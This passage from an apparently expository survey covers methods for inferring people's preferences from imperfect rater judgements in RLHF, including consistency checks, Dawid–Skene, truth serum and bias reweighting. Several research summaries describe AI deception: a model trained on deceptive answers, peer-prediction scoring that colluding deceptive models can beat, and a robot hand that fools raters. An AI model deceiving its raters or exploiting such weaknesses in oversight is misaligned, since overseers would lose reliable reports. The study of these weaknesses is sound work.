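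Evidence about how a person reaches a decision could help identify her preferences when her choices cannot. In another of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob, and only one possible hand can beat hers. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice decides to stay in. She may want to win his money and think the odds favor her, or she may have the opposite goal of pleasing him by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. If we could see that she considered the cards and ignored Bob's manner, we would conclude that she wanted the money.

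That requires knowing what the steps in Alice's reasoning stand for, which is hard to establish in a human brain. In everyday life we would instead watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this usually works, but they argue that it works only because we already make many normative assumptions about other people.

### Learning biases from data

Developers might prefer to learn people's biases from data, since a wrong guess about a bias can do harm. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because he underestimated the work. A system that blames impatience instead might conclude that he enjoys long nights of writing. Trying to help him, it could then delete his draft so that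 he can write it again.

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner and the reward together. Because of the impossibility result, they needed extra assumptions. They first assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, which rules out explanations that change arbitrarily from one task to the next. But this still allows for someone who always pursues the opposite of what she wants. So they also assumed either that the person is close to rational or that the observer already knows what she wants in some of the tasks.

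They tested these methods on 12 kinds of simulated people moving around small grids. Some were impatient, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident, and half of the 12 also made random errors. Each method's score is the true reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
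| Learn planner and rewards, starting from a nearly rational planner | 85–86% |
| Assume that people are rational apart from random errors | 79.7% |
| Assume that people are perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Learn planner and rewards with no such starting point | 2.6% or less |

Learning the bias worked better on average than assuming the wrong bias, but only with one of the added assumptions. Without them, the method failed almost completely, as expected from the theorem.

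The flexible approach also lost accuracy because its learned planner was a neural network that could only approximate good planning. For a perfectly rational simulated person, it recovered about 87 percent of the reward, compared with 98.1 percent for an exact planner. The exact planner recovered between 87.5 and 98.9 percent for people with a systematic bias but no random errors, even though it modeled them as rational. For people who made random errors, it recovered between 8.7 and 92.1 percent, with the lowest score for someone who was otherwise rational. Shah and colleagues conclude that systems will need to combine learning from data with prior knowledge of human biases.

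The paper used no data from real people. It also acknowledges that people probably have different biases in different tasks, which undermines the assumption that made learning possible. Raters' errors on arithmetic questions, where a developer knows which answer they should prefer, may be a poor guide to their errors when judging advice about tiredness.

### How accurate a model of the rater has to be

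Chan, Critch and Dragan found that a correctly modelled bias can make a person's wants easier to infer, because it can make people with different wants act differently. *Human irrationality* gives the example of a driver who has to merge into traffic. A far-sighted driver merges the same way however much she cares about speed, so her driving reveals almost nothing about that preference. A short-sighted driver tries to overtake by leaving the road if she cares a lot about speed, and simply merges if she cares less. In a simulation with four possible rewards, the far-sighted driver's behaviour gave almost no information about which reward was hers, while the short-sighted driver's gave about half the information needed to identify it.

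If raters always chose the better answer, every vote would be 100–0, whether the gap in quality was tiny or huge. Developers can estimate the size of the gap from votes only because raters make more random errors when two answers are close in quality.

This advantage depends on knowing the bias. In the simulations in *Human irrationality*, treating a biased person as rational apart from random errors could be worse than ignoring her behaviour. But a model with the right kind of bias and the wrong strength often did much better than one that assumed only random errors. The study used simulated people partly because nobody has an independent record of what real people want. Experimenters who were wrong about which biases affected their subjects could also misjudge what those subjects wanted, and would have no way to find out.

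In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate work out mathematically how much error such models tolerate when a computer infers goals from actions. One model assumes noisy choice, in which better actions are more likely. It leads to the correct best course of action if the person's most likely action in each situation is the best one and she takes every action at least occasionally. Similarly, with ratings, the better of two answers gets the higher score as long as most raters choose it, whatever the exact percentages. But if the computer must rank all courses of action correctly, the only error the noisy-choice assumption tolerates is a wrong value of β. A model that assumes perfect rationality tolerates no error.

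*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) examines how large errors in an inferred reward can become. It measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank every course of action identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. A tiny error about how much a person discounts the future can put the inferred reward about 0.5 away from the true one. Small errors in the observed behaviour can be equally damaging, because very different rewards sometimes produce nearly the same behaviour. For example, if one answer's share of the vote against another changes from 50.5 to 49.5 percent, their ranking reverses.

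This looks much worse than the result by Hong and colleagues discussed earlier, in which a better model of the person guarantees a tighter limit on the error. Skalse and Abate object that this guarantee depends on an opaque condition that may not hold in typical cases, and that two rewards can be close in squared error and still rank everything in opposite orders. But their own results describe the worst case, which they accept might be avoidable if the developer considers only a limited set of plausible rewards that includes the true one.

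A rough model can be enough for a particular decision. In the earlier example of impatience, answer A was better than B for the tired woman by 3 that evening, while B brought a later benefit of 10, which she counted at only a quarter of its value. B therefore seemed worse to her by 0.5, and about 38 percent of people like her would vote for it. Suppose a developer knows this vote share and the 3, but not the size of the later benefit. The developer can work out that the later benefit added 2.5 to her judgment of B. If she counts later benefits at a fraction f of their value, the full benefit is 2.5/f, which is 10 if f is a quarter and 7.5 if f is a third. B is better overall whenever this is more than 3, which is true for any f below about 0.83, so the developer can rank the answers correctly without measuring her impatience precisely. But the developer has to assume that her impatience is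 a mistake, and that she doesn't simply care more about tonight.

### What people already know about mistakes

Developers already know something about people. We judge each other's aims and errors every day, and we often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. These assumptions rule out absurd explanations, such as that the student wanted to miss his deadline. Developers can therefore still learn what people want, but the theorem means that every method for doing so relies on some assumption about mistakes, even if nobody has written it down.

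The difficult cases in practice are in the middle of the table, where a choice is partly taste and partly bias. People agree that a misclick is an error and that display order should not matter, but they agree less about other choices. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about which answer to a puzzle about gambles was rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing arguments. Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Armstrong and Mindermann use both studies to argue that an account of someone's mistakes also reflects the culture and personality of whoever gives it. Judgements about flattery, reassurance and deference are likely to vary at least as much.

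Shared knowledge of mistakes is mostly about how people fail to get what they want, so it helps less with identifying their interests. Even if we could perfectly separate the woman's planner from her reward, we would learn only what she wants. If she has stopped wanting to see a doctor because her clinic closed, that change is part of her reward, and her planner may be working perfectly. A desire theorist might accept her wants as a guide to her interest, but an objective list theorist would need a further assumption about which wants are good for her.

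For the tired woman as first described, what people already know is enough to identify the mistake, because choosing answer A is wrong by her own standards. If she understands the risk and still declines the test, she may not be making a mistake. Most people would still say that health is good for her, but a developer can't tell from that how much health is worth to her compared with peace of mind, or whether anyone else should decide.

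## Detecting unreliable judgements through consistency and agreement

A developer who doesn't know which of two answers is better can still check whether a rater gives the same judgement when asked again and whether different raters agree. These checks use only the raters' responses, so they don't require an objective criterion for what is in people's interests. They can reveal judgements that raters made carelessly or invented on the spot, but not a mistake that every rater makes every time.

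### Answers without a settled opinion

People often answer questions on which they have no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political questions twice, months apart, their two sets of answers were only weakly related on several issues. Many respondents seemed to have no stable attitude to report. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes, and think people give them to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Adding a "don't know" option to a survey can change the results greatly. A rating form that forces everyone to favour one side records votes from people who have no preference.

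The psychologist Paul Slovic described a different problem. People often construct a preference when asked for one, from whatever considerations come to mind. Some of the evidence comes from preference reversals, which he and Sarah Lichtenstein reported in 1971. When choosing between a bet with a likely small win and a bet with an unlikely large one, people often chose the likely win but put a higher price on the other bet. Similarly, a rater might choose answer B over answer A when she sees them side by side, but give A the higher score when she rates each one alone. The learned reward would then depend on whether the developer asked for comparisons or scores.

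Ghafouri and colleagues apply this research to RLHF and sort ratings into four kinds. The examples in the table come from PRISM, where some people scored the same response more than once.

| Kind of rating | What it reflects | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | no preference at all | a routine greeting, scored 10, 50 and 100 | leave it out or give it little weight |
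| Constructed preference | a judgement made on the spot from whatever stood out | a neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artifact | a fault in the task, or a misreading of it | a reply that only repeated the user's message, scored 47 and 1 | fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | a real attitude, though perhaps not yet a firm one | a reply agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 | train on it |

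A constructed preference still contains some information. Someone who picks A over B in three-quarters of contexts has a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a developer can reasonably train on it. Collecting more non-attitudes only adds cost, because they contain no information.

### Testing one rater at a time

A single rating doesn't reveal which kind it is, so the developer has to ask again under slightly different conditions. Ghafouri and colleagues describe four tests:

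- **Repetition.** The rater judges the same item again after a delay. Different answers suggest a non-attitude.
- **Rewording.** The rater judges two items that mean the same thing in different words. A large difference suggests a constructed preference.
- **Order.** The rater sees the same two answers in the opposite order. A changed choice suggests a shortcut, such as picking whichever comes first.
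- **Related items.** The rater judges several items that involve the same value, such as privacy. Scattered judgements suggest that the rater has no coherent position on it.

The same rate of consistency can have different causes. Suppose raters repeat a comparison and 80 percent of them make the same choice as before. This could happen if 40 percent of them are guessing, and so match their earlier choice half the time, while the rest always choose the same option. It could also happen if everyone has a stable preference but records the wrong choice about 11 percent of the time. Two more rounds would help to distinguish these explanations. Among raters who changed their choice between the first two rounds, half would change again between the next two if they were guessing, but only 20 percent would if they had recorded a choice by mistake.

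Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that testing raters' consistency by repeating 5 percent of the items adds about 5 percent to the cost of a project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat so that people don't remember their answers. This is enough repeats to catch most people who guess, but too few to rank everyone else, because a rater who is consistent 80 percent of the time will usually match anywhere from 13 to 19 of 20 earlier choices.

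None of the four tests catches a rater who consistently interprets the criteria differently from the developer. "Helpful" may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. A rater who takes it to mean supportive could choose the more supportive answer every time, regardless of order or wording. To find such differences, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing raters about how they understand the criteria, or checking whether particular items work differently in different groups of people.

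### Results from PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They counted a pair of similar items as inconsistent if the same person's scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9 percent) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7 percent) in PluriHarms. For comparison, two scores picked at random between 0 and 100 would differ by at least that much about 72 percent of the time.

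The PRISM figure depends heavily on which pairs are included. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved the same response, and in the other 71 people may have been scoring responses that differed in quality. In an appendix, the figure is 55 percent for a much wider pool of nearly 44,000 pairs with similar prompts.

For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the 44 inconsistent pairs in which the prompt, response and model were the same. In these pairs the same person judged the same text twice, which is close to the test that Wu's choice-blindness experiment left out. Ghafouri's team classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

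These proportions rest on few cases and on the researchers' own judgement. They called a case a non-attitude largely when they could not think of any preference that would explain the scores. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar small talk ended up in this group, but the method made that likely. The researchers acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look identical. They also examined only inconsistent ratings, which would miss a person with no opinion who consistently gives everything a 50, so the results don't show how common non-attitudes are overall.

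Three pairs of prompts in PluriHarms made what the researchers considered the same request in different words, and 16.7 percent of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and a reworded version 0. Large differences were much more common for the reactor pair (24 percent) than for a pair of harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives (5 percent).

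However, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. On average, people scored the two reactor prompts 80 and 65, so some may have seen a real difference between them. It is a normative assumption that a change of wording should not matter, just as it is for the order of answers on a screen, but the assumption about wording is easier to dispute.

### What happens when a developer drops inconsistent raters

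Ghafouri and colleagues also measured how much each PluriHarms rater's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy or child harm:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of random groups of the same rater's scores

A ratio well below 1 means the person treats prompts on the same theme more alike than prompts chosen at random. Raters with below-median ratios judged prompts to be 13.2 points more harmful on average. Dropping the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts.

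If inconsistent ratings were only random noise, the two groups should have had similar averages, so the 13-point difference is important. The 18.6 percent is harder to interpret, because Ghafouri and colleagues do not explain how it relates to their detailed results. In those results, which simulate panels of five raters, 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent raters voted and 11 when only the less consistent ones did. They also compare each half of the raters with the full pool but not with a randomly chosen half, which would have shown how many verdicts change for reasons unrelated to consistency.

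The ratio can also penalise people for telling prompts apart. Take two prompts about privacy, one about how schools store grades and the other about how to obtain a particular pupil's records. A rater who gives both 90 has no variance within the theme, while one who gives them 10 and 90 looks inconsistent, although most people would trust her judgement more. This might partly explain why the "consistent" raters were stricter, since anyone who condemns everything on a theme will score well.

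More generally, filtering by consistency favours raters with firm opinions, whether or not those opinions are sound. Suppose 100 people compare answers A and B, and 60 of them always choose A because they like reassurance. The other 40 weigh the comfort against the risk of a missed illness and choose B 70 percent of the time. A gets 60 + 12 = 72 percent of all votes. When asked again, those 40 raters repeat their choice only 58 percent of the time, so a strict filter would remove them, and A would then get every vote.

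Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody has yet shown whether filtering or reweighting by consistency produces better reward models. They also found that age, education, politics and other personal characteristics predicted very little of the inconsistency, so a developer can't avoid the problem by recruiting a particular kind of rater.

### Rating tasks as surveys

Survey researchers have long known that the design of a question affects the answers, especially when it asks for opinions rather than facts. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) applies this to training data. It describes earlier research on offensive language in which results changed when a labelling task appeared on two screens instead of one, or when the questions came in a different order. Its own experiments show that the design of the task also affects the performance of models trained on the labels.

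D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* that RLHF is a hybrid of survey research and content moderation, and that it falls well short of the usual standards for survey research. Developers often don't establish that their questions measure what they want to measure, or define the population whose views the raters should represent, and their methods for combining and interpreting the answers have similar weaknesses. Training for raters can also be minimal. Teaching materials from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2026) describe the common practice as giving people a PDF of instructions and starting production immediately, with no feedback or chance to ask questions.

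The comparison with content moderation affects how far agreement between raters can count as evidence. D'Alonzo and colleagues note that developers tell raters in advance what counts as good behaviour, then filter out or merge any remaining disagreements. If the instructions favour a warm tone, most raters may choose answer A for the tired woman, and their agreement will show mainly that they followed the instructions. After reading OpenAI's public documents from 2017 onwards, D'Alonzo and colleagues conclude that companies disclose too little for others to evaluate whose views their systems reflect.

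Developers can also train people to be consistent. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried to bring people's stated preferences closer to the formula a learning algorithm assumes. They showed people the quantities in the formula, taught them to apply it, or changed the wording of the question, and all three had significant effects. This is useful if people already have a goal and need help expressing it. But once people have learned a rule, their consistency no longer shows that they would have held the preference without it.

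### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Counting votes treats every rater as equally reliable. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates how reliable each person is, even when nobody knows the correct answers. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Take the majority verdict on each item as provisionally correct.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy from how often they match these verdicts.
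3. Work out the probability of each verdict again, giving more weight to accurate raters.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose five raters decide whether each of ten medical answers contains an error. Anna and Ben always agree with each other, while Carl, Dora and Eve are careless. All five agree on three of the answers. On each of six others, two of the careless raters disagree with Anna and Ben. Carl, Dora and Eve each do so on four of those six. On the last answer, Anna and Ben report an error and the other three don't.

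The majority sides with Anna and Ben on nine answers out of ten, so the method first estimates their accuracy at 90 percent. Carl, Dora and Eve each match the majority on six, which gives them 60 percent. A vote from someone who is 90 percent accurate multiplies the odds of a verdict by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, and a vote from someone who is 60 percent accurate multiplies them by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. If errors and correct answers are equally likely at the start, the odds that the last answer contains an error are

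(9 × 9) / (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5) = 24 to 1

Anna and Ben's two votes therefore outweigh the other three. In the next round, their estimated accuracy rises to 98 percent and the others' falls to 51 percent, so the careless votes count for almost nothing. The full Dawid–Skene model also estimates each rater's error rates separately for each true category, so it can identify, for example, a rater who catches every faulty answer but also marks many good ones as faulty.

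The method assumes that raters make mistakes independently. Suppose that Carl, Dora and Eve are careful but never notice a missing blood test, while Anna and Ben are nurses and notice it in four of the ten answers. All five agree on the other six. Carl, Dora and Eve are then always in the majority, so the method rates them as perfect and the nurses as 60 percent accurate. It then assigns more confidence to the wrong verdicts than a simple three-to-two vote would justify.

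The method also has to assume that raters are mostly better than chance, because reversing every verdict and replacing every accuracy a with 1 − a would explain the votes equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same ambiguity between a person who competently pursues what she wants and one who competently pursues the opposite. Starting from the majority verdict leads to the more sensible explanation, but the votes alone don't justify that choice.

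### Truth serum and surprisingly popular answers

A minority that knows better can sometimes win if raters also predict how others will vote. Drazen Prelec introduced this idea in 2004 as the Bayesian truth serum. Each person gives an answer and estimates what share of people will give each possible answer. Part of the person's score is

information score = ln(actual share giving the same answer / average predicted share)

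The average is geometric, and a second part of the score rewards accurate predictions. The method gives people a reason to be sincere because they tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who likes answer B will usually expect B to be more popular than other people expect, and therefore to earn a good score. Under Prelec's assumptions, telling the truth is the best strategy as long as everyone else does too.

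A later method by Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy uses the predictions to choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted. In the earlier example, 80 people chose answer A and 20 nurses chose B. The 80 think the choice is obvious and predict that 90 percent will pick A. The nurses know that most people overlook anaemia, so they predict 85 percent. The average prediction is about 89 percent for A and 11 percent for B. B gets 20 percent, so it is the surprisingly popular answer. The information score is about 0.6 for the nurses and −0.1 for everyone else.

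This works because the nurses know something the others don't, and know that the others don't know it. If the 20 votes for B had come from people who simply preferred short answers, and everyone had predicted an 80–20 split, neither answer would be surprisingly popular. If everyone had predicted 70–30, A would be the surprisingly popular answer.

Prelec designed the truth serum for subjective questions, so the "truth" it rewards is a report of what people really think. It gives a person who has sincerely come to prefer reassurance no reason to say anything else.

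### Peer prediction for AI outputs

The truth serum belongs to a family of methods called peer prediction, which score a person's answer by how it relates to other people's answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used one to evaluate and train language models without an answer key. Several models answer the same question. Another model, called the expert, estimates how likely one of these answers is (the target), first without help and then after reading a different model's answer (the source). The source earns

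score = ln P(target, after reading the source) − ln P(target)

If reading the source raises the target's probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the source scores ln 2.5, or about 0.92. If the probability falls to 0.1, it scores about −0.69. The rationale is that someone who understands a problem can often predict where others will go wrong, while a poorly informed answer is little help in predicting a better-informed one.

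In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Training it on 120,000 pairs of answers ranked by peer prediction then restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert used for the ranking was about 60 times smaller than the model. Asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly worked less well. Peer prediction was often better at spotting deception when the expert was much weaker than the models it assessed. Qiu and colleagues suggest this is because a weak expert can't solve the problem itself, so it relies more on what it reads and is affected more by whether an answer is honest or deceptive.

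The correlation between average peer prediction scores and accuracy varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The method may therefore be least reliable for questions without a structured solution, such as personal advice, where developers most need an alternative to an answer key.

It can also fail when too many participants deceive. In a test with four participants, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when two or more of them were deceptive. With a much weaker expert, honest answers still scored higher when two were deceptive, but the results were mixed when three were. The mathematical guarantee covers only a participant who deceives alone, not groups that collude.

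Human raters could defeat peer prediction without colluding if they relied on the same easy cue. Suppose nine raters in ten always choose the longer answer, the tenth always chooses the more accurate one, and length is unrelated to accuracy. The expert predicts one rater's vote from another's, and has access only to the votes and the habit of the rater whose vote it reads. A vote based on length makes other votes much easier to predict, so it scores 0.49 on average, compared with 0.005 for a vote based on accuracy. The careful rater could therefore score about a hundred times as much by switching to length.

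Qiu and colleagues' theorem does not rule this out, because it defines honesty as reporting one's "personal answer", whether or not that answer is true. The theorem assumes that all participants have the same expectations about how answers relate or, in a weaker version, that there are many participants and their expectations are representative. Under those conditions, people have no reason to misreport what they believe, but if they all believe the same falsehood, the method rewards them for reporting it.

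### Distortions that pass every check

In the earlier example, 70 percent of raters chose a flattering answer over a plain one. One group of raters might vote this way because they value flattery, and another because they share a bias towards it, even though flattery is bad for them. If this bias stays the same over time and across wordings, orders and related items, the two groups will give the same votes, repeat them equally often and make the same predictions about each other's votes. Every method described above uses only these data, so it must give the same result for both groups.

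Adapted preferences can easily be of this kind. For example, the town's clinic might have been closed for so long that nearly everyone there has stopped wanting to see a doctor.

| Check | What people in the town do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | choose reassurance again a month later | consistent |
| Rewording and order | choose it in every version | consistent |
| Related items | also prefer home remedies to medical tests | consistent |
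| Dawid–Skene | match the majority | high estimated accuracy |
| Surprisingly popular answer | slightly underestimate how many neighbours agree with them | reassurance confirmed |
| Peer prediction | cast votes that help to predict their neighbours' votes | high scores |

An adapted preference persists, unlike a misclick, which happens once, or a constructed preference, which may last only while the question is on the screen. It usually fits a person's other preferences, because all of them developed under the same conditions. Neighbours who lived through the same closure may have adapted in the same way, and people in the town report the preference sincerely. Ghafouri and colleagues list four signs of a genuine preference: it is stable over time, holds when the question is reworded, predicts what people do and fits their related attitudes. The townspeople's preference for reassurance has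 all four, including the link to behaviour, since they make no effort to see a doctor.

A distortion becomes visible only if it varies between people or conditions. A developer could recruit raters from another town where the clinic stayed open, and their votes might differ sharply from the first town's. But with 100 raters from one town and 50 from the other, the Dawid–Skene method will tend to treat the 100 as accurate and the 50 as inaccurate, whichever town they come from. The developer can learn from the comparison that access to a doctor affects the votes, but deciding which town to trust again requires a normative assumption, this time about which circumstances help people judge well.

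## Correcting judgements with models of bias, belief and hindsight

A developer who suspects that raters share a distortion can try to correct their votes instead of waiting for someone to disagree. This requires a model of what went wrong, such as a list of known biases or an estimate of what raters believed when they voted. Every such model implies a standard for the right vote, and researchers have drawn that standard from very different sources.

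### Giving doubtful votes less weight

In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate with a history of protest, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people choose the second, but it cannot be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. If people who make this mistake rate an assistant's answers, a reward model trained on their ratings learns the mistake too.

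Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, propose giving these votes less weight. An AI judge reads the question, the two answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability, D, that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The vote then gets its own value of β, the rationality parameter in the Bradley–Terry formula:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k · (θ − D)))

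Here θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply β falls. In the main experiment θ was 0.4 and k was 30, so β is almost 1 when D is 0.2 and about 0.05 when D is 0.5.

Suppose 75 raters pick the wrong answer about Linda and 25 pick the right one. If β is 1 for everybody, the wrong answer leads by ln 3, or about 1.10. If the judge recognises the error and β drops to 0.05 for those 75 votes, the best fit puts the right answer ahead by about 2.4. Lowering β equally for all votes would not help, because it would change the size of the lead but not which answer is ahead.

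Horter and colleagues tested the method on questions designed to provoke 29 cognitive biases. Each question had one correct answer and one answer typical of the bias. They simulated raters who often chose the biased answer, trained a reward model on the votes, and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter language model. Before this training, the language model answered 42.4 percent of the 2,900 test questions correctly.

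| Biased votes for each sound vote | Correct answers, fixed weights | Correct answers, weights set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Guessing between the two answers would score about 50 percent, so a score of 1.8 percent means ordinary training taught the model to give the biased answer almost every time.

The improvement depended on how well the judge recognised each bias. For the 21 biases that it recognised more than 85 percent of the time, the share of correct answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with fixed weights. For the four that it recognised less than 55 percent of the time, the gain was at most one point. Horter and colleagues also added random noise to the judge's scores, and the weights still did more good than harm when its accuracy had fallen to 57 percent. But a judge that shares the raters' bias would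 err systematically, by approving the votes it was supposed to catch.

The researchers also knew the right answer to every question, which a developer often doesn't. For each bias, they used 20 labelled examples to check whether the judge tended to favour the wrong answer, and reversed its scores if it did. They chose k and θ by how well the results separated correct answers from biased ones.

A smaller test showed that the judge needs to look at the rater's actual choice. The trained model got 54.6 percent of answers right when the weights depended on that choice, but only 9.4 percent when they depended solely on how tempting the situation was, which was no better than with fixed weights. A rater who resists the tempting answer to the Linda puzzle has given an especially informative vote, and a rule that discounts all votes on tempting questions discounts that one too.

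The tired woman's question has no answer key. A judge that treats the preference for reassurance as a bias would rank answer B above answer A, even though B got 20 votes and A got 80, while a judge that treats it as an ordinary preference would keep A first. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, and reply that they reinterpret votes only where long-running psychological experiments have shown people to be less rational. That is a good reply for the Linda problem, because probability theory shows which answer is correct. It is weaker for impatience, because experiments can show that a person's choices conflict without showing which choice is the mistake.

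### Ignorance and temptation

An observer can also try to explain a person's choices by what the person did not know or could not resist. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that compares many possible people, who differ in their likes, beliefs, impatience and carelessness, and calculates which of them would most probably have behaved as the observed person did.

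The program represents impatience by weighting a reward d days away by 1/(1 + kd). With k at 1, $110 tomorrow is worth 55, less than $100 today, but $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44, more than the 3.23 for $100 in 30 days. This is the same kind of reversal as in present bias.

In the main example, Alice sets off on the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. If she had wanted doughnuts from the start, she could have gone to an identical shop nearer to where she began. The program infers that she either acts very erratically or wanted the café and failed to foresee the temptation. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the shop, which suggests that she also wants the café and knows the doughnuts would tempt her.

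Evans and colleagues then gave the program data on three outings by one person, who chose doughnuts twice and the café once. The program estimated a 0.59 probability that she prefers the café. A program that allowed only for random error inferred that she prefers doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise.

The person was invented, so the researchers could not check the program against her real preference and compared it with other people's opinions instead. Of 50 people who saw the same three outings, 54 percent (plus or minus 7 points) thought she preferred the café. That is close to the program's 59 percent, but the margin of error includes an even split. Evans and colleagues list finding an alternative to human opinion among their priorities for future work. The program also assumes that the person's preference is what she would choose if delay made no difference. Someone who thinks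 a doughnut now is worth a little regret later would reject that assumption.

Ignorance is easier to deal with. Suppose Beth's longer route also passes a noodle shop, which is closed. She may have taken that route to avoid doughnuts, or because she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed. Her path fits both explanations, so the program keeps both. We could decide between them by finding out what Beth knew, without judging what she ought to eat.

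Decisions under uncertainty can reveal more about a person's preferences than decisions made with full knowledge. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) shows that a person's trade-off between two kinds of mistake is easier to identify when the decisions are less certain, even if the person does not decide perfectly. Suppose the tired woman would have a blood test only if the chance of anaemia were above 5 percent. She then regards a missed case as 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 times as bad as a needless test. If she always knew in advance whether she was anaemic, she would have the test only when she was, and her choices would not reveal how she weighed the two mistakes. This method requires knowing what she thought the chances were, because a woman who overestimates the risk looks the same as one who fears the illness more.

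### What the rater thought the system did

In an early experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but viewers thought it had grasped the ball and rated it well. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) suggests that a developer who knew about this misperception could still use the rating. The rating shows that the viewers value a grasp, so the developer should credit it to grasping and not to what the hand actually did.

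The theory discussed earlier, in which raters see only part of what happens, had them assign probabilities to whole sequences of events. Lang and Forré think this is unrealistic and assume instead that people judge by features, such as whether a program works or has a security hole. In their model,

rating = sum over all features of (how strongly the rater believes the feature is present) × (how much she values it)

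The true value is the same sum, but with each feature's actual strength instead of the strength the rater believed it had. A developer who knows what the rater believed can solve for how much the rater values each feature, then apply those values to what the system actually did.

Suppose a rater scores two programs that both work and both have a security hole. She misses the hole in the first program and rates the program 4. She notices the hole in the second and rates that program −3. A working program is therefore worth 4 to her, and a hole is worth −3 − 4 = −7, so the first program's true value is 4 − 7 = −3. The developer can learn from her mistaken rating because the developer knows she missed the hole.

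If she had missed the security hole in every program, her ratings would contain no information on how much she minds security holes. Even a reward that favours them would fit her ratings perfectly. Lang and Forré show that this ambiguity disappears, roughly, if one can build every combination of features that can occur in reality by adding and subtracting combinations that the rater believed she saw. The rater can therefore misjudge many outputs, as long as she has recognised each important feature in some output.

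The correction relies on the rater's own values, so it is less open to the charge of paternalism than reweighting is. It is difficult because the developer has to know which features matter to the rater, how strongly each one is present, and how strongly she believes it is present. Lang and Forré relax this requirement by letting the developer use a broader model that can express everything the true model can, though the broader model may leave more of the reward undetermined. They suggest building the broader model from the internal representations of large AI models, but they describe this as a preliminary proposal and have not tested it.

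The choice of features can also bring a value judgement back in. Lang and Forré point out that a single feature called "goodness" could fit any ratings, but measuring it would require knowing how good each output is. Developers face a milder form of this problem with a feature like "helpful", because whether answer A is helpful to the tired woman is the question in dispute. By contrast, an engineer can determine whether a program has a security hole.

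### Rating after the consequences

A simpler way to correct a rater's beliefs about the future is to collect the rating after the outcome is known. Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and letting people suffer from bad advice to get better data would be unethical, so Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, simulate the consequences and collect the rating afterwards.

Their main setting is a shop similar to the one in *Machine Bullshit*, where only the assistant can see the product details. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, plays a customer with a specific requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. It talks to the assistants of two shops, decides what to buy from each, learns whether the purchase meets the requirement, and only then says which shop it prefers. For comparison, the researchers trained other assistants on preferences that the simulated customer gave right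 after the conversation.

A purchase that doesn't meet the requirement scores −1, and leaving without buying scores 0. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. If two televisions with 8K resolution cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the more expensive one scores 0.77.

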